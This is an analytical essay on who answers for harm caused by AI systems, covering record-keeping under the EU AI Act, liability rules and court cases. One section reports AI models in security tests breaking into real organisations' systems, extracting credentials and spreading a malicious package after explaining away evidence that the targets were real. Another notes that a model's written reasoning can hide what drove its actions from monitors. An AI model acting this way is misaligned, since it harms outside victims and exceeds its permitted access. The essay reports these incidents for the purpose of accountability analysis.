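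Random checks would solve part of the problem. After 20 working days, the officer would have checked 1,400 decisions and found about 42 errors, enough to estimate that the system gets between 2% and 4% of its drafts wrong. The agency's managers could then decide whether that rate is acceptable, and answer for that choice. But the officer should no longer have to sign for decisions that nobody has checked.

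Hiring nine officers might not be enough either. Schmitz and Bryson warn of *automation bias*, the tendency to trust a computer's output indiscriminately. Manheim and Homewood warn that a human whose job is to approve computed decisions can provide only a "veneer" of oversight.

The agency's logs would show some of this. A series of approvals 42 seconds apart is good evidence that nobody checked the files. But *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, timestamps and errors are insufficient when humans and AI work together on high-risk tasks, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or a breakdown in oversight. Here, such a log would not show whether the officer had the authority to reject a draft, or which manager decided that one officer was enough.

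### What a model's written reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they act, but this text may leave out what drove the action, so it can't be relied on as a full record of why they acted.

This weakens the log of the system's behaviour as evidence of *why* the system did something, and weakens any testing or monitoring that relies on reading the model's reasoning. It doesn't affect the records of code, libraries, data and hardware, or of what the model received, which tools it used and what it produced. Those records can still show who built, tested and released the system.

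Bankers give incomplete accounts of their motives too, so auditors trace the money. Investigators can similarly rerun a model with slightly different inputs to see what changes its behaviour, but only if the company has kept the exact version that caused the harm. The routine records Bryson calls for therefore matter most when the model's own explanations are unreliable.

### The EU's record-keeping rules

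The AI Act requires much of Bryson's list for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a benefit. Bryson welcomed these duties in 2024 because the records make product liability easier to enforce and to defend against.

*Article 12*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, requires that high-risk systems be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. Companies must keep them for at least six months, which seems short for harms that victims discover late. Providers must also collect and review experience from the use of their systems, which the appliedAI Institute describes as post-market monitoring. Separate technical documentation covers how providers built and tested the system.

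| Bryson's record | Closest duty in the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Code: what, when, why and by whom | Documentation of the development process and the reasons for key design choices, but not the author of every change |
| Libraries, data and hardware | Documentation of third-party tools, the origin of training data, and hardware |
| Testing before release | Test logs, and reports that the people responsible have dated and signed |
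| Monitoring and maintenance in use | Automatic logs and post-market monitoring |

The Act sets detailed minimum contents for logs only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must record the start and end of each use, the database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. The Act sets no such explicit minimum for the hypothetical benefits agency, although knowing who checked a decision matters just as much there.

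The duties for high-risk systems don't apply yet. Lawmakers postponed them in amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including benefits, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

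The amendments also simplify documentation for smaller companies, but they keep one duty that Bryson should like because it makes companies record why they consider a system exempt from the high-risk rules. Under the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, a provider that considers a system on the Act's list harmless enough to be exempt must still document that assessment before release, and national authorities can ask to see it.

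One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. Companies that follow them will be presumed to comply with the Act. The European Parliament reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Auditors who want to ask Bryson's questions about best practice still lack most of the official standards for judging the answers.

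## Deciding who answers after harm

Records can show who built, tested and ran an AI system, but a legal rule is still needed to determine which of them pays when the system causes harm. Under the rule in Bryson's 2018 essay, the manufacturer, owner or operator pays unless it can prove due diligence, and local prosecutors handle most of the enforcement. She warns that without such a rule, malicious actors will try to escape liability for their software by blaming its autonomy or consciousness.

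The rule mainly shifts the burden of proof about care from the victim to the company. In an ordinary negligence case, the victim must show that the company was careless, which is hard when the company holds the evidence. Under Bryson's rule, the victim would presumably only have to show that the system caused the harm, and the company would then have to show that it took care. In the essay, Bryson does not say how a court should choose between a manufacturer and an operator who both contributed to the harm.

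Prosecutors are an odd choice to enforce Bryson's rule, because in a criminal trial the prosecution normally has to prove guilt. But Canada has treated many regulatory offences much as she suggests since a 1978 Supreme Court decision about pollution by the city of Sault Ste. Marie. The prosecutor proves the act, and the accused can avoid conviction by proving due diligence. Her rule would suit offences like these much better than it would suit manslaughter.

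### The company, not the programmer

Bryson refined the rule in a 2026 interview with InfoQ. She thinks some people put too much responsibility on programmers by treating them like doctors, who need a licence and have a personal duty to each patient. Faults in software don't correspond neatly to individual programmers. A programmer who notices a problem may have a moral obligation to blow the whistle, but the liability lies with the whole company. As carmakers already do, a company that bought faulty AI software still answers to its customers, then recovers the money from the supplier if the contract allows this and the supplier is solvent.

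Holding companies liable makes sense for compensation, since few programmers could pay for a serious accident. It is less convincing as deterrence, which Bryson says works only if the penalty reaches the people inside the company. A fine paid with shareholders' money may never affect the manager who cut the testing budget. Company liability therefore also needs a rule for executives, which Bryson does not offer in the interview.

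### Liability with and without fault

Bryson's rule is a form of fault-based liability, because a company that proves it took care pays nothing. Under strict liability, a company pays for harm from a defective product however careful it was. Suppose a company sells 100,000 robot mowers, and its thorough tests miss a software fault that injures five people, costing each of them €40,000. Under strict liability, the company pays €200,000, or €2 per mower, which it can add to the price. Under Bryson's rule, the company pays nothing because it can prove due diligence, and each victim bears the €40,000 loss.

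European manufacturers have faced strict liability for defective products since a 1985 directive, so Bryson isn't quite right to describe her rule as the one that other sectors already follow. The new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces the 1985 directive and expressly counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026.

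A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must also consider how any ability to keep learning after release affects the product. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but some presumptions make this easier. For example, courts must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence. They must also presume the defect, the link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

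The directive does not list proof of care as a defence. The closest defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered given the state of scientific and technical knowledge, regardless of how hard the company looked. Bryson's rule is tougher in one respect, though, because it counts missing records against the company, while the directive only requires the company to disclose evidence it has.

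The directive also matches her view of suppliers. A victim can claim from the maker of the product or, in many cases, the maker of a faulty component. Whoever pays can then claim from the others, and no contract can reduce what the victim receives. But the directive is narrower than Bryson's rule in other ways. It protects only individuals, and only against death, injury, and damage to property or data that they don't use purely for work. It generally doesn't cover a business that only uses someone else's AI system, so victims of that business's carelessness must rely on national law.

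Member states must adopt the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The law firm Reed Smith (2026) reported in *EU Product Liability Directive* that, as of late summer, only three states had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws, seven were at an early stage and five had made no known progress. Delay matters because victims generally can't use a directive against a private company until their state makes it national law.

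### California's ban on the autonomy defence

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the harm, the excuse that Bryson warned about in 2018. The rule is in *Civil Code section 1714.46*, which *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

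The ban is a precaution, as an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no example of a defendant who had used the excuse successfully. The analysis covered an earlier draft that contained only the ban. Two business groups feared that courts would read that draft as excluding all evidence about an AI system. The final version lists the defences that remain.

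The law helps victims less than Bryson's rule would, because they still have to prove their whole case. A company can also argue that nobody could have foreseen what its system did.

| | Bryson's rule | EU directive | California's AB 316 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may have to pay | Manufacturer, owner or operator | Mainly manufacturers and importers | Anyone liable under existing law |
| Who proves fault or defect | The company must prove it took care | The victim must prove a defect, with help from presumptions | The victim, as before |
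| Does proof of care defeat the claim? | Yes | No | Yes, in a negligence case |

### The Uber death in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, eight months before Bryson's essay, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with Rafaela Vasquez at the wheel to take over if necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reconstructed the crash from the car's data.

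The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different times. Each time it changed the label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. When the software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, a delay built in to prevent false alarms postponed braking for one second. Uber had also disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking whenever its own software was driving.

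Investigators could explain the crash very well from the data, but it took them longer than Bryson's account of such accidents, which said they are explained "within a week". The NTSB published a preliminary account after two months and its full findings in November 2019.

Her statement that the companies that built the car "are held to account" is only partly true here. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks, for an undisclosed sum. But in March 2019, eight months before the NTSB published its full findings, a county prosecutor found no basis for holding the company criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

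Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone, from a 2019 paper, fits this outcome fairly well, since only the driver was convicted. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, the nearest human absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Vasquez had more control than the term implies, since she could have braked, and the NTSB named her distraction by her phone the probable cause. But it also criticised Uber's safety procedures, driver supervision and failure to guard against complacency. Uber's managers made these choices, as well as the decision months before the crash to cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

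### Air Canada's chatbot

A much smaller case went the way Bryson would want. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could buy a full-fare ticket to his grandmother's funeral and claim a discount afterwards. But the airline accepted such requests only before the flight and refused to pay. Moffatt went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that its chatbot was a "separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers rejected that argument in February 2024, writing that the airline is responsible for all the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. He ordered Air Canada to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars in damages, interest and fees. The California Senate Judiciary Committee cites the airline's argument as an attempt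 to use the defence that AB 316 now bars.

Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, so nobody needed to inspect the software. Rivers found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it therefore lost under an ordinary fault-based rule. But the decision does not bind other courts, and the new EU directive would not help a customer in Moffatt's position because it does not cover purely financial losses.

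### Claude models in outside systems

The 2026 incidents happened during hacking tests in an environment run by Irregular, an outside testing company. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), three Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. One model extracted credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Another published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 real systems in about an hour.

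Anthropic had transcripts of the tests but began reviewing them only in late July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's staff identified all three incidents by the day after the review began. The earliest dated from April. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Anthropic largely accepted responsibility, saying it was approaching the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone", though it added that Irregular could also have taken precautions. At first it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. A month later, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added two alignment failures. The models may have explained away evidence that the targets were real, and they were willing to cause harm to complete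 a narrow task. Anthropic suspected that flaws in its training environments had contributed. Its explanation therefore led back to decisions by its own staff, as Bryson would expect.

Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and will let employees share confidential information with the investigators. Neither the July nor the August post mentions compensation for the victims.

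The European Commission asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing their replies on 6 December, and cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or January. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, but it exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during tests. A fine would not compensate the victims. The new Product Liability Directive would not help them either, because they are organisations.

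Some European politicians want to fill this gap. The Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, wanted the rules to cover testing and development. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. But the Act relies on fines, so victims still have to sue under whatever national law applies.

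### Harm that nobody could foresee

In Tempe and in Anthropic's tests, people had left out fairly obvious precautions. In 2004, Andreas Matthias described a harder problem, which he called the responsibility gap. People are normally responsible only for what they can know about and control. A machine that learns may act in ways its makers could neither predict nor prevent, so it seems unfair to blame them, and there is no one else to blame. Matthias thought society must either give up such machines or accept that its traditional ideas of responsibility don't cover them.

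Schmitz and Bryson, writing about public bodies, blame responsibility gaps on design decisions and argue that any institution whose design allows such gaps should look "evidently negligent". They also blame design for moral crumple zones, because designers decide whether the person overseeing a system can control it.

This reply works well for most real cases. Nobody at Anthropic could have predicted which company a model would break into, but anyone could have predicted that a model told to hack computers might hack real ones if it had an internet connection. Courts usually ask whether a company could have foreseen the general kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. True responsibility gaps are therefore probably rarer than Matthias's argument suggests.

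The reply doesn't cover every case, however. A developer could follow best practice throughout and its system could still cause a kind of harm that no expert had anticipated. Schmitz and Bryson could say that releasing an unpredictable system was itself a design decision. But if that alone made the developer negligent, due diligence would never be a defence. If due diligence remains a defence, the developer pays nothing. Bryson's liability rule therefore leaves victims without compensation in the case that worried Matthias.

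Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, suggest a solution by separating four senses of responsibility: causing an event, having duties that come with a role, being legally liable, and being morally responsible. A developer may deserve no moral blame for an unforeseeable accident and still be the best party to pay for it, because it profits from the system and can buy insurance. Strict liability would make the developer pay. The EU directive is not fully strict because it excuses defects that nobody could have discovered, but states can remove that excuse, and Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it. Bryson could accept strict liability for compensation and keep due diligence as a defence against punishment without changing the rest of her position.

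### Harvard's "canine" proposal

Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center would allocate liability differently. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes their "canine agentic framework", which draws on medieval English law about animals. The framework sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them.

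| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody clearly can |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | "Pomeranian", such as a city's chatbot for businesses. The owner corrects mistakes and compensates victims. | "Fox", such as an open model that thousands of developers have modified. Society mostly tolerates it, but a malicious or extremely careless creator could be liable. |
| **High risk** | "Pit bull", such as a self-driving car. Regulators watch it closely, and the manufacturer or operator can be liable. | "Wolf", such as a network of agents that earn money and create more agents. Regulators might struggle to hold anyone liable. |

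The Harvard group agrees with Bryson about systems that have owners. But Bryson wants the same basic standards for all software, while the Harvard framework treats systems differently depending on how dangerous they are and explicitly allows for systems that have no responsible human. This makes it more useful for dealing with an agent that outlives its owner.

It can be hard to decide when a system has no owner. Farrar gives the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face as one version of the wolf scenario. But OpenAI built those agents, ran them and disclosed what they did, so they were closer to an escaped pit bull. If a system counted as ownerless whenever a company lost control of it, companies could escape liability through carelessness. Bryson's rule handles this case better, because a company that lost control would still have to prove due diligence.

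English common law also eventually made the keeper of an animal known to be dangerous pay for the injuries it caused, however careful the keeper had been. If the same principle applied to high-risk AI, self-driving cars and hospital systems would be subject to strict liability, while a company with a low-risk chatbot could still defend itself by proving due diligence.
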